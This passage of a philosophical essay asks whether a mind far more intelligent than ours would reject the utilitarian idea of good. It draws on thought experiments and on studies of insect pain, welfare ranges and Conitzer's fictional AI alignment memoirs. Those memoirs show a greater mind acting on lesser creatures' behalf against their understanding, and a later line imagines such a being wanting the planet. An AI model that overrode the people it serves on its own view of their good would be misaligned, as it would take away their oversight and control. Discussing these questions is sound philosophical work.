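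A defender might try to identify progress without using any moral standard. *Vindicating universalism* (Blunden and Lane, 2024) examines one such attempt by Kitcher and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who judge a moral change by the method that produced it. Doctors trust a drug more when a double-blind trial supports it than when a few patients happen to recover, because the trial guards against known biases. Similarly, a debate about slavery that excludes the enslaved is a bad way to find out whether slavery is acceptable, because slaveholders can ignore inconvenient testimony and mistake their own interests for the natural order. Anderson and Kitcher conclude that moral inquiry should include everyone affected, and that societies should test new arrangements by living under them.

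If this worked, it would give the intelligence-gap argument what it needs. A greater mind could use a better method than ours, and we could recognise that the method was better without agreeing with its results. But Blunden and Lane argue that the method contains a moral assumption. Anyone who insists on hearing the enslaved as equals already holds that all human beings have equal moral standing, which is one of the conclusions that slaveholders rejected. This assumption is weaker than the impartiality in the utilitarian good, since someone can grant every human being equal standing and still owe more to her own children, but it is still a substantive and recent moral view.

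Blunden and Lane's own defence of equal standing is practical. They argue that norms of this kind help large groups of strangers to cooperate, and do so best when people follow them for their own sake rather than for the benefits. This may give people confidence in equal standing, which is all Blunden and Lane want from the argument. It would not persuade a solitary mind, which has no strangers to cooperate with.

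The best reply to the objection is that a standard can be useful even if it is later changed or rejected. Physicists who accept general relativity reject Newton's account of gravity, but they still think he improved on his predecessors and can explain why his predictions were so nearly right. Morality may work the same way. Many abolitionists opposed slavery because they believed that all people were children of God. An atheist can reject that reason and still think, for a reason of her own, that they were right to oppose slavery. Buchanan and Powell are wary of defining in advance what counts as moral progress, because people can be wrong about what morality demands. A more intelligent observer might therefore agree that abolition, votes for women and the end of judicial torture were improvements, but reject the human explanation of why.

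This answers the charge of self-contradiction, but it also limits how much the greater mind can reject. General relativity could replace Newton's theory only because it makes nearly the same predictions for cannonballs and planets. A greater mind that upheld past moral changes as progress would likewise have to reach nearly the same conclusions about the treatment of slaves, women and torture suspects, and those conclusions depend in large part on how badly people's lives went. It might explain the importance of well-being in a way that no human could follow, or add other goods to it. But if it found that the suffering of the enslaved had never mattered, it could not also tell us that abolition was progress for the reasons we were beginning to grasp, and we would have no series of improvements for it to continue.

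## Thought experiments about insects, aliens and superior beings

If the history of moral change does not show that a greater mind would reject the utilitarian good, the case that it would rests mainly on the comparison with crickets. Writers have made similar comparisons for centuries, using giants, bees, ants, sea turtles and visitors from other galaxies. We can't learn from them what a superior being would think, because a human author made up its opinions, but we can use them to check whether an idea makes sense and what someone has to assume to reach a given verdict.

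### A giant visits Europe

In Voltaire's satire *Micromegas*, from about 1752, the giant Micromegas visits the Earth from a planet of the star Sirius. He is 120,000 feet tall and has almost a thousand senses. His companion from Saturn, who is 6,000 feet tall, sees no one and decides that the planet is uninhabited. After finding a whale, he decides that only whales live there. With a microscope, they then discover a ship full of philosophers returning from the Arctic. The philosophers measure both giants by trigonometry, and they all give the same answers when the visitors ask how far away the moon is and how much air weighs. But when Micromegas asks what the soul is, the followers of Aristotle, Descartes, Malebranche, Leibniz and Locke all disagree with one another.

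In *Micromegas*, Voltaire mocks human vanity. A theologian tells the giants that their worlds, their suns and they themselves exist solely for mankind, and they laugh uncontrollably. Here greater minds find a human idea partial, but utilitarians reject that idea too. On the main moral question that comes up, Micromegas agrees with utilitarians. He shudders when he learns that a hundred thousand men in hats are fighting a hundred thousand men in turbans over a patch of mud that none of them cares about. He is briefly tempted to crush the whole anthill, and then he feels pity.

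Micromegas's agreement is not evidence about real giants, because Voltaire wrote his lines. But the story shows that a huge gap in size and knowledge doesn't by itself produce a disagreement about ethics, and that an author who wants one has to add it. Before leaving, Micromegas gives the philosophers a book that he says will show them the point of everything, but its pages are blank. Readers can take this to mean that no such explanation exists, or that one exists but humans can't read it. The intelligence-gap argument depends on the second reading.

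### Different duties

Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Darwin wanted to show that any social animal would acquire a conscience if its intellect became about as developed as ours, though not necessarily the same conscience. In his account, such an animal has lasting social instincts and brief, strong impulses such as hunger. Once it can remember its past actions, it feels dissatisfied whenever it has given in to an impulse at the expense of its companions, because the impulse has faded and the social instinct has not. Language then lets the group express how members should act for the public good, and habit strengthens their obedience.

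Darwin's bees are only as intelligent as people, so they illustrate the view that values depend on the valuer better than they illustrate the intelligence-gap argument. They also may not have a different idea of good. The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse describes their duty as getting their brothers out of the house as winter approaches. A bee could defend this on grounds of well-being, since idle males would eat the honey and the hive would starve. She would be giving her brothers' interests too little weight, but humans have often done the same to one another.

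Henry Sidgwick replied to Darwin that a *superior* bee would surely look for a milder way of controlling the population. Darwin was unconvinced, and noted in his second edition that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. Sidgwick concluded from the intelligence gap that a wiser bee would be more utilitarian, which is the opposite of the conclusion at issue here. He gave little argument for this, and most people who say she would be less utilitarian give little argument for their view either.

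In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson (1986) go further than Darwin. They imagine an intelligent alien species whose members consider it highly moral to practise cannibalism and incest, kill their parents, love darkness and decay, and eat one another's faeces. Ruse and Wilson think evolution gives every species "epigenetic rules", which are inherited biases in how its members' minds develop. For example, children who live at close quarters before the age of about six rarely form strong sexual bonds with each other later, even if they are unrelated and adults encourage them to marry. Human cultures have turned this inhibition into a taboo against incest. A species with a different history would have different rules and feel just as certain of them, so Ruse and Wilson conclude that no moral principles exist outside the nature of particular species.

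They add that an objective morality would be redundant, since people would still think about right and wrong exactly as they do now if it didn't exist. If it did exist, we would have no reason to assume that evolution had led us to it, and they suggest that, for all we know, it makes cannibalism obligatory.

Their list of alien duties provokes disgust, but much of it has little to do with harm. A love of darkness and decay hurts nobody. Eating faeces may be healthy for an animal with the right digestion. Even cannibalism is fairly harmless if the aliens eat only those who have already died. These examples mostly test human feelings about purity, which people have been giving up as a basis for morality. A utilitarian could approve of much of what these aliens do.

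To threaten the utilitarian good directly, Ruse and Wilson would need aliens who understood suffering, including their own, and thought it didn't matter. Such aliens are harder to imagine if, as Ruse and Wilson hold, feelings of happiness evolved to reinforce useful behaviour, because a species that worked this way would have something like well-being to care about. Aliens who care about their own well-being but not at all about strangers' are much easier to imagine. Ruse and Wilson's argument therefore threatens impartiality more than the other two parts of the utilitarian good.

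Explaining how a belief evolved does not settle whether it is true. Ruse and Wilson mention that people divide the continuous spectrum of light into four basic colours, and that Dani volunteers in New Guinea learned colour words that fitted those four about twice as quickly as words that cut across them. This is good evidence of an inherited bias in how people see light, but the light still exists. In *The Decent of Man*, Ruse (2017) recalls Sidgwick's 1876 argument that evolutionary theory was "ethically superfluous".

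Robert Richards, in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, denies that Ruse and Wilson's aliens are possible. Richards, a historian of science, agrees that morality evolved but argues that it is still objective and binding on everyone, and that we can't coherently conceive of one that differs fundamentally from ours. According to Eduardo Frajman's 2019 review of *The Cambridge Handbook of Evolutionary Ethics*, which Ruse and Richards edited, the reasoning is that humans evolved to be altruists, that altruism needs the guidance of reason, and that principles such as the Golden Rule reduce to altruism. If so, an alien code without any altruism would presumably not count as a morality.

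This may be right, but it rules out less than it seems to. Darwin's bees are extremely altruistic, so Richards would have to say that their morality is fundamentally the same as ours, even though it requires them to kill their brothers. Frajman also objects that humans evolved to cooperate within their own group and be wary of outsiders, so our evolved altruism does not imply that everyone is equal. If human altruism doesn't lead to impartiality on its own, Richards's argument can't guarantee that an alien's would.

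### Visitors who might use us

Many people think it is acceptable to sacrifice an animal if the total benefit is large enough, but not to sacrifice a person for the benefit of others. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick calls this "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Later in the book he imagines beings from another galaxy who are as far above us as we are usually thought to be above animals, and asks whether it would be acceptable for them to treat us the same way. Perhaps the rule against sacrificing people forbids it only for the sake of other people, a limit we would not notice until we met superior beings.

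The philosopher Richard Rorty reportedly asked a blunter version of this question: if aliens with vastly superior intelligence came to eat us, what argument could we give against it that would not also apply to our eating beef? Peter Fosl (2007), answering a reader who had sent in the puzzle, called it deeply provocative and said he opposed eating beef partly for the reasons it brings out.

These stories make people uncomfortable about animals, but they do little to undermine the utilitarian idea of good. Visitors who treated us as a conscientious person treats cows would weigh our pleasures and pains against the benefits of using us. They would be applying the utilitarian standard to humans and exempting themselves from it. Nozick thinks this standard is inadequate even for animals, and asks whether it would be all right to breed natural slaves who were content with their lot. But humans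 have made that objection themselves, so it doesn't depend on any visitors.

The visitors could even justify eating us on utilitarian grounds. Nozick's best-known objection to utilitarianism is the utility monster, a being that gains enormously more from each sacrifice than its victims lose, so the theory seems to require that everyone be sacrificed to it. People who recoil from this have a reason to doubt the utilitarian good, but that reason comes from a human intuition, and the monster itself would not object.

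Nozick's most useful variation involves visitors who, as children, pass through every stage of moral development that human psychologists have identified. They then pass through fourteen more, each necessary for the next, and can't explain the later stages to us. They say that, as morally mature beings, they can see that it is permissible to sacrifice us for their sake, though they couldn't see this when they were at our level. This is a much better case for the intelligence-gap argument than the cricket, because the visitors once held views like ours and later abandoned them.

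Nozick answers that a sequence of stages can end in decline, since people must pass through all the earlier stages of life to reach senility, and that doesn't make senility desirable. He also accepts that such authorities would affect how confident we could be, because we know we are fallible. Both points seem right. If the visitors had also outperformed us on every question whose answer we could check, dismissing them would be arrogant, but we would still be relying on their word about the one question that decided whether they could use us.

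A visitor might also claim priority over humans because it mattered more morally, rather than because it knew better. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being's interests could deserve priority over a human's, as a human's do over a frog's.

A superhuman might have far more of something that already counts morally, such as pleasure, rationality or the capacity for friendship. The philosopher Schwitzgebel points out that we don't give extra consideration to people who feel more joy and misery than their even-tempered neighbours. There may be a threshold above which everyone counts equally, in which case the superhuman would be our equal. To count for more than we do, it would need so much more of the quality that it differed from us in kind, or experiences so rich that they outweighed ours in practice, as a utilitarian puts people before mice without denying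 that mice count.

A superior being might have a property we can't conceive of, which Schwitzgebel calls Z, that raises it above us as our capacity for ethics raises us above sea turtles. A turtle can feel pleasure and pain, but it can't consider an ethical norm and decide to follow it, and it could never understand cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel can describe Z only abstractly, and he accepts that anyone who thinks moral standing depends on one thing, such as pleasure, can deny that Z counts. People who think it depends on several things have no clear reason to believe that humans possess them all. A utilitarian will say that Z matters only if it affects how well a life can go. So Z is a serious problem for people who already think that something besides well-being gives a being moral weight, but it gives others little reason to adopt that view.

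Finally, it might be impossible to count people. An artificial person that could split into a hundred copies and later partly merge again might deserve the consideration due to one person, a hundred, or some number in between. This is awkward for anyone who believes that each person counts equally. A utilitarian has an easier time, at least if well-being consists of experiences, because she can add up the experiences without deciding how many people had them.

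Mattering more in any of these ways would not make a being a better judge of what is good. A creature that felt a thousand times as much pleasure as we do might still be very bad at reasoning about ethics.

### Who can compare two kinds of life?

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed a way of deciding who is qualified to judge between pleasures. He was answering the complaint that a theory that values only pleasure is fit for pigs. Mill replied that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that one pleasure is better than another if all or nearly all the people who know both, and can enjoy both, clearly prefer it. He thought hardly anyone who knows the pleasures of the intellect would agree to become a contented pig. If the pig disagrees, he argued, that is because it knows only its own side of the question.

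This test extends easily to minds greater than ours. Such a mind might know our pleasures as well as its own, while we would know only ours, which would put us in the position of the pig. The intelligence-gap argument needs a reason to defer to the greater mind that doesn't simply assume that intelligence brings moral authority, and this test supplies one. Utilitarians can't easily dismiss the test, because one of utilitarianism's founders proposed it.

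Mill's test ranks pleasures, so if a greater mind preferred its own pleasures to ours, it would only have found a better form of well-being, which utilitarianism can already count. An absolute preference could be a more serious problem. Mill thought that competent judges would not give up some higher pleasures for any quantity of a lower one that they were capable of enjoying. Suppose that, similarly, no number of happy human lives could equal one hour of the greater mind's experience. Adding up well-being cannot give this result, because if each human life has some fixed positive value, enough of them will exceed any finite amount. This is a real difficulty for aggregation, but critics of Mill found it without appealing to superior beings.

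Mill's test also disqualifies many minds more intelligent than ours, because a judge must have experienced what it judges and intelligence alone doesn't ensure this. Conitzer considers an artificial intelligence that is vastly superior to us in every intellectual respect but has no access to what it is like to be human, or perhaps to be anything. He compares it to a colour scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and doesn't know what it is like to see red. Such a mind might predict every word a grieving widow would say, but by Mill's test it still wouldn't be qualified to judge whether grief was bad.

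Even Mill's own judges only partly meet his requirement that they know both kinds of pleasure. They know food and sleep as humans do, and a pig may enjoy mud in a way no human has experienced. A mind that had begun as a human would be better placed to compare human pleasures with its own, and so might Nozick's visitors, whose childhood resembled our maturity. But Mill also said that people who know both kinds of pleasure and choose the lower have usually lost the capacity for the higher. Humans could say much the same of a greater mind that had once enjoyed friendship and no longer saw the point of it.

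Conitzer puts humans in the position of the greater mind in seven fictional memoirs about AI alignment, the problem of getting an artificial system to act as people want. Humans play the part of the system, and ants play the part of the people. In one memoir, humans who get great satisfaction from killing anteaters breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the ant colonies for the pleasure of spearing them. In another, humans fill Mars with laboratories that work on protecting the ants, who remain on Earth in unmodified ant hills because the Ant Hill is a sacred concept. In the last, the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has humans accelerating ants to nearly the speed of light.

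Conitzer wants to show that no way for a lesser mind to direct a far greater one looks satisfactory, because the best options lie outside the lesser mind's concepts. The memoirs make a strong case for this, but they don't show that the ants are wrong about what is good. Readers can see that the anteater farms are bad for the ants and that an antifungal would be good for them, and the ants would object to the farms too if they understood what was happening. The ants lack knowledge of what could help or harm them.

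Conitzer also remarks that the council might end up maximising something like the ants' combined pleasure minus their pain, though it would then be following its own view of what is good for ants rather than theirs. So the fallback he mentions for a far greater mind acting on behalf of creatures it can't consult is a rough version of the utilitarian good. That may only show what occurs to a human author, but human authors also invented every superior being who rejects the utilitarian good.

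### Have we already crossed the line that matters?

In the stories about giants and visitors, the greater beings can correct the humans' opinions. Crickets, as far as anyone knows, have no ethical views to correct, but people have learned what crickets need. Someone who thinks crickets can feel will agree that food and warmth are good for them, and that other things are good for other creatures. A greater mind that stood in the same relation to us would agree that health and friendship are good for people, though it might not find this very interesting.

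A cricket moves towards warmth, but a woman can ask whether the cold gives her a reason to light a fire, whether a stranger's being cold gives her a reason too, and whether her answer merely reflects how her parents raised her. Defenders of human ethics can give a threshold reply, which holds that this ability to reason about reasons makes humans different in kind from crickets, because a creature that has it can question any of its concerns. A greater mind would be better at such reasoning, but we could still follow some of it, as a beginner can follow some of what an expert says.

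The philosopher William FitzPatrick, whom Frajman quotes, makes a similar point against people who think evolution dictates our morality. He argues that rational agents can step back from their evolved dispositions and judge them by what they think is truly worthwhile. Darwin's bee could do this too, and might begin to question whether she should kill her brothers. Kelly Smith suggests in *Manifest Complexity* that all beings capable of reflecting on morality may share a kind of moral valuation.

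Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* uses the threshold reply to defend experiments on animals. The Gorgons are aliens to whom our greatest cities are like ant mounds, and they are debating whether to experiment on us. The post argues that if they have no morality, it is meaningless to ask whether they would find this permissible, and if they have one, they will recognise us as fellow moral agents and leave us alone. For the case in which they attack anyway, it quotes Bernard Williams, who thought the only question left would be which side you were on. The post is too optimistic about what moral agents will do, because the ability to reason about reasons makes it possible to see that others count but does not ensure it. People have generally known that their enemies could reason morally, and have enslaved and killed them regardless.

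The philosopher Robert C. Jones, whose conversation with the post's author prompted the example, replied in the comments that moral agency comes in degrees. Children acquire it gradually, he argued, so there might be super-moral agents who have more of it than we do. The author answered that something can come in degrees and still have a limit, as temperature does at absolute zero. But absolute zero is a lower limit, and Jones's point was that moral agency may extend above the human level.

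The best answer to the threshold reply is that there may be another threshold. A cricket could not have conceived of reasoning about reasons, so the fact that we can't conceive of anything beyond it is very weak evidence that nothing is there. Nozick's fourteen further stages and Schwitzgebel's property Z both express this possibility, which seems impossible to rule out. But it establishes only that a greater mind might see something that changed everything, not what that would be, and crossing a threshold doesn't have to cancel what came before. When our ancestors began to reason about reasons, they still thought pain was bad, and they became able to notice that other people's pain was bad for the same reason as their own. Anyone who expects the next threshold to overturn such beliefs needs a reason, and it is hard to see where one could come from if the threshold is inconceivable to us.

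In *The ethics of ET*, the philosopher Tim Mulgan considers what would follow if scientists discovered life that had arisen independently of life on Earth. Humans have explored so little of the galaxy that a second case nearby would mean that life is common, and it would be puzzling that no civilisation has visibly transformed the galaxy. Perhaps none can, or perhaps none wants to. The second explanation must hold for every civilisation, because a single exception would be visible for a very long time. Mulgan suggests that objective values could explain this uniformity. On this view, any civilisation that understood the universe well enough to reshape it lastingly would also discover those values, and the discovery would change what it wanted.

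These values could not be the standard utilitarian ones, because aliens who wanted to maximise total well-being would fill the galaxy with as many happy beings as possible, and we would notice. Mulgan proposes that advanced aliens might instead prefer to contemplate the universe without interfering in it, or might have concluded that nothing is worth doing. In either case, beings with completely different histories would have surpassed human understanding and then converged on values that many humans reject.

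This is an unusually direct attempt to find evidence that sufficiently advanced observers would give up the utilitarian good, and Mulgan describes his conclusions as very speculative. The argument requires objective values that move everyone who discovers them, which many philosophers deny. It also assumes that utilitarian aliens would be conspicuous. Mulgan's possible explanations for the silence include aliens who have moved into a virtual reality and aliens who gather in the cold outer reaches of the galaxy, where computing is most efficient. Either group might be producing an enormous number of happy lives that nobody on Earth can see. Until someone finds a second case of life, the simplest explanation for the silence may be that there are no intelligent aliens.

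## What is known about crickets, and how utilitarians count them

Nobody has met a being far more intelligent than humans, like the giant from Sirius, but humans are far more intelligent than the crickets in the intelligence-gap argument. How people study crickets, and what they do once they suspect that crickets can suffer, is the nearest thing we have to evidence about how a large gap in intelligence affects moral judgement.

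### A hot iron and an antenna

A person who touches a hot pan pulls her hand away before it hurts. Biologists call the detection of harmful stimuli nociception, and use "pain" only for the unpleasant feeling that may come with it. Insects certainly have nociception. One common argument that they feel no pain was that injured insects go on walking, feeding and mating as usual.

Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, noted that nobody had tested this claim and did so with 82 bees. They touched one antenna of some bees with a soldering iron heated to 65 °C, touched others with the unheated iron, and left the rest alone. In the first two minutes, bees touched with the hot iron spent an average of 6.7 seconds grooming that antenna and 0.8 seconds grooming the other. With the cold iron, the averages were 1.2 and 0.6 seconds.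 The effect didn't last, and over the full 25 minutes of filming, bees groomed the touched antenna more than the other whether or not the iron had been hot.

*Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* describes a similar test by University of Sydney researchers, including the entomologist Thomas White and the philosopher and biologist Kate Lynch. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?*, they bought 80 adult crickets from a pet supply company, half of them male. Each cricket went through three treatments in random order: five seconds of the hot iron on one antenna, the cold iron, and handling with no iron. Observers who did not know which treatment a cricket had received then scored ten minutes of film. Crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the affected antenna after the hot iron as after the cold one, and groomed it for about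 four times as long as after handling alone. The grooming faded over several minutes. Neither the crickets' sex nor more stressful surroundings made a difference.

In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (November 2026) looked for longer-lasting responses to injury. People with nerve injuries sometimes find mild warmth painful, a condition called allodynia. The researchers cut the foot off one middle leg of 100 black garden ants, burned the same foot on another 100, and handled 100 more without injuring them. Four days later, they put the ants on a hot plate and raised its temperature in steps from 25 to 42 °C. The ants with a missing foot sped up at 36 °C and the uninjured ants at 38 °C. The burned ants sped up only at 40 °C, although they began spending more time moving at a lower temperature than the uninjured ants did. Thirty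 of the burned ants had died by then, and the burns had probably damaged the survivors' legs. Vorjans and colleagues call their evidence "far from conclusive", which seems fair.

In 2022 a group of animal-behaviour researchers proposed eight criteria for pain, originally for crabs and lobsters. As ScienceAlert lists them, three concern anatomy: receptors for harm, brain regions that combine information from different sources, and pathways that connect the two. The other five concern behaviour: the animal responds differently to harm when given painkillers, weighs harm against reward, tends its injuries, learns to avoid what hurt it, and seeks out painkillers when injured. Crickets now meet five of the criteria. Nobody has yet shown that they have the connecting pathways, weigh harm against reward, or seek painkillers, but researchers have studied crickets much less than flies, which meet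 six. The 2023 review *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* found no evidence that any insect or crustacean prefers painkillers.

### What behaviour can show

These experiments do refute the claim, which sceptics relied on, that insects never tend their injuries. In 2017, according to *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*, there were no reports of bees grooming an injured body part for a prolonged period, which would have pointed to something more than a reflex. Bumblebees and crickets have since roughly met that test, though the bees did not groom for very long.

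Other experiments make a simple reflex an unlikely explanation. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, let bees choose between unheated feeders and feeders at 55 °C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the unheated ones held a strong sugar solution, but used the hot feeders more as that solution got weaker. They recognised the feeders by colours they had learned, so the choice involved memory and the brain.

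However, a brain can weigh harms against benefits without feeling anything. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) give the example of a chess program that weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board. A student could build a robot that rubbed whichever of its antennae was hot, and nobody would think it felt pain. Similarly, bumblebees in experiments became more willing to try ambiguous options after an unexpected drop of sugar, but *Do Insects Have Emotions?* notes that the sugar may simply have increased their appetite.

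White and Lynch reply, in Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*, that nobody can directly observe experience in any animal, including humans. That is true, but we have better evidence of pain in people than in crickets. A man who doubts that his neighbour feels pain can ask her, and he knows that her brain is built like his own. With crickets, he has only their behaviour and some rough anatomical evidence, which can make pain more likely but can never prove it.

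A far more intelligent mind might have the same difficulty with us, however well it predicted our behaviour. If it decided that we felt nothing, it could fully accept the utilitarian good and still give us no weight. That would be a factual mistake, and greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

### Estimating a welfare range

A utilitarian who suspects that crickets can suffer needs to know how much they can suffer. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, tried to estimate this for eleven farmed species in *Welfare Range Estimates*. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst states it can be in. If humans have a range of 1 and an animal has a range of 0.5, its best and worst experiences are about half as intense as ours. An animal's total capacity for welfare is this range multiplied by its lifespan.

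Nobody can measure how intense a bee's feelings are, so the researchers reasoned from what feelings might be for. Feelings might motivate animals, help them learn, or let them compare options on a common scale. On any of these theories, animals that learn and decide in more complex ways may have a wider range of feeling. The researchers therefore searched the literature for evidence of over 90 traits, such as the ability to stop making a response that no longer brings a reward.

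Duffy explains the calculation in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*. A reviewer's judgement that a species "likely" has a trait becomes a probability between 75 and 100 per cent, and weaker judgements become lower probabilities. A computer then simulates the species 10,000 times, assigning each trait at random according to these probabilities. It adds up the traits and divides by the total for humans, who by assumption have them all. The team did this with several different formulas, combined the results, and multiplied by the probability that the species is sentient, meaning that it can feel anything. They also made a small adjustment for how quickly an animal's eyes register change, which may indicate how much experience it fits into a second.

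| Animal | Median welfare range (human = 1) | 5th to 95th percentile | Median probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 | 42% |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 | 22% |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 | 4% |

The welfare ranges come from Rethink Priorities and the probabilities of sentience from Duffy. Neither gives a figure for crickets. Duffy puts the median probability of sentience at 23 per cent for ants and 18 per cent for cockroaches, but all these estimates predate the experiments with hot irons.

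Relying heavily on any of these numbers would be a mistake. The estimates of a bee's welfare range run from zero to nearly half of a human's. The method treats a trait that nobody has studied as absent, so less-studied animals score lower. Duffy admits that one exponent in the formula for sentience is somewhat arbitrary and that a larger or smaller one would be equally justified. Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees have a wider welfare range than salmon, but let the result stand because it had no principled way to change it. In *New Open Access Book*, Bob Fischer, who edited the book that came out of the project, expects the estimates to change as people learn more about animals and humans.

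*Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* uses a different method, which takes an animal's number of neurons as a fraction of the human number and raises it to some power. With an exponent of 0.188, the results roughly match those in the book that Fischer edited. For an insect with a hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a person, that exponent gives a welfare range of about 0.11. An exponent of 1, which makes the welfare range proportional to the number of neurons, gives 0.00001. The choice between these exponents changes the insect's weight by a factor of more than ten thousand, and no experiment has shown which exponent is right.

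### The sums

Fortunately, the main conclusion doesn't need a precise figure. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has one millionth of a human's capacity for well-being, together they have

10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³

times the capacity of one human. There are a little over eight billion people, so this is about 1,200 times the capacity of all humanity. One millionth is also a low figure by the standards of the table, where the median for black soldier flies is 13,000 times higher. Someone who thinks there is only a one in ten chance that insects feel even that much can divide the total by ten, and insects will still outweigh humans by more than a hundred to one. Since there are over a billion insects for each person, humans come out ahead only if one person counts for more than a billion insects.

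The same calculation applies to beings with a greater capacity for well-being than humans. A single being with ten billion times a human's capacity would outweigh all living humans, whose share of the combined capacity would be about 45 per cent. A second such being would reduce that share to under 30 per cent. Anyone who accepts the calculation for crickets will find it hard to object to this one, since both use the same formula and differ only in whether the well-being is spread over many small minds or concentrated in one large one.

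Both calculations keep all three parts of the utilitarian good. Humans lose their majority because they were never entitled to one under the formula. They seemed to have one only while they were counting themselves and at most a few large animals.

These totals also measure capacity, not how well anyone's life is going. If most insects have neutral lives, they add very little value to the world, and if most have bad lives, they subtract from it. The totals also don't determine which choice is best, because a utilitarian compares how much each option would change well-being. Curing a woman's migraine does just as much good in a world with 10¹⁹ insects as in a world with none. Humans lose out only when helping them competes with helping insects or the enormous being. A being that could cure migraines without giving anything up would have a utilitarian reason to do so, but this may not help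 humans much if it also wants the planet.

### Accept the conclusion or reject the principles

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's essay in the journal *Ethics* (April 2026) sets out the downward calculation as an argument with two premises. The ethical premise is that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for conscious states such as pleasure and pain. The scientific premise is that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. Together they imply that the interests of insects vastly outweigh ours. A parallel argument about artificial intelligence starts from the premises that beings that can deliberate consciously at least as well as humans deserve at least equal rights, and that AI systems will soon be such beings. It concludes that humans will have to share their position or lose it.

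The two philosophers argue that if certain widely held principles are correct, then, given recent work in animal science and computer engineering, humanity deserves far less priority than it usually gets. They disagree about what to conclude from this. One is tempted to accept that humanity deserves less priority, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify whatever principles imply it.

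Logic can't settle which of them is right, because anyone who finds the conclusion of a valid argument incredible can reject one of its premises instead. The choice depends on which is more certain, the principle that equal suffering matters equally or the conviction that people matter more than ants. Both rest on human judgements. The conviction may be suspect because people hold it about themselves, and they have been wrong about their own importance before. Many people accept the principle because of what it implies about slavery or the treatment of women, and they may never have thought about what it implies about ants.

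Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine giving the problem to a visiting alien who has our science and our range of ethical views, and who would rather credit too many beings with feeling than too few. They doubt that the alien would give humans the priority that humans give themselves. The alien only needs to have no stake in the outcome and to apply some of our principles consistently, so it doesn't have to be more intelligent than we are. It might well find human practice as biased as the intelligence-gap argument implies, but it would be using a human idea of good to judge that practice, so the example counts against the claim that such an observer must reject the idea.

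The essay reviews three books and finds each more moderate than its own principles. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes a duty to take precautions for any "sentience candidate", a being for which the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility and is rich enough to help people design precautions. Birch includes all adult insects, because they have a brain structure called the central complex, but excludes larvae, in which it has not fully developed. The precautions must be proportionate, and he would let panels of ordinary citizens decide what counts as proportionate.

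Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that panels of human citizens will protect human interests. London kills huge numbers of insects every year, and no panel would vote to demolish it. If species had seats in proportion to their numbers, their probability of sentience and how much they can feel, insects could have a hundred representatives for every human one. But Birch doesn't have to count this way. The duty he proposes is to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, and many people who accept it would deny that small sufferings add up to outweigh large ones. The objection is more damaging to someone who accepts adding up suffering as utilitarians do and then leaves the result to a vote.

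Jeff Sebo, the philosopher who wrote *The Moral Circle* (2025), thinks it could be true that insects matter morally, that every being that matters has an equal stake in its life, and that the value of lives adds up. If all three are true, a runaway trolley should hit one human stranger rather than two ants. Sebo avoids such advice mainly by appealing to special relationships, to people's better knowledge of how to help one another, and to policies that benefit both humans and animals, such as ending factory farming. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that if human interests are so small a part of the total, his approach is like advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often.

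In a 2023 article, Sebo named the problem the "rebugnant conclusion", a pun on the philosopher Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In Sebo's version, if we had to choose between a population of humans and a population of ants, and the ants would have more pleasure in total, we should choose the ants, other things being equal.

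Sebo accepts this in principle but denies that it has much practical effect now. Most insects die very young, so their lives may contain more suffering than pleasure, and creating more of them would then do harm. Humans might also be useful as caretakers, and if they survive long enough to settle the galaxy, they could create far more happy beings than the Earth can hold. These points are reasonable, but they make the case for keeping humans depend on how useful humans are. Sebo expects the best long-run population to be either many more beings that are much smaller than us or far fewer that are much larger.

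Others would treat the conclusion as absurd and reject an assumption behind it. They could give up aggregation by denying that tiny amounts of well-being add up to outweigh a human life, or give up impartiality by counting a unit of human well-being for more than a unit of an ant's. Rethink Priorities thinks giving up impartiality is very hard to defend. Doing so also raises the question of why beings above us should not have the same privilege, by one of the routes to superhuman standing that Schwitzgebel has described. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to suppose that humans are just above the last threshold that matters. People who give up aggregation are in a better position, because they can refuse to sacrifice one person for any number of ants without claiming that humans are special. They could still have trouble with the enormous being, which has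 all its well-being in one life.

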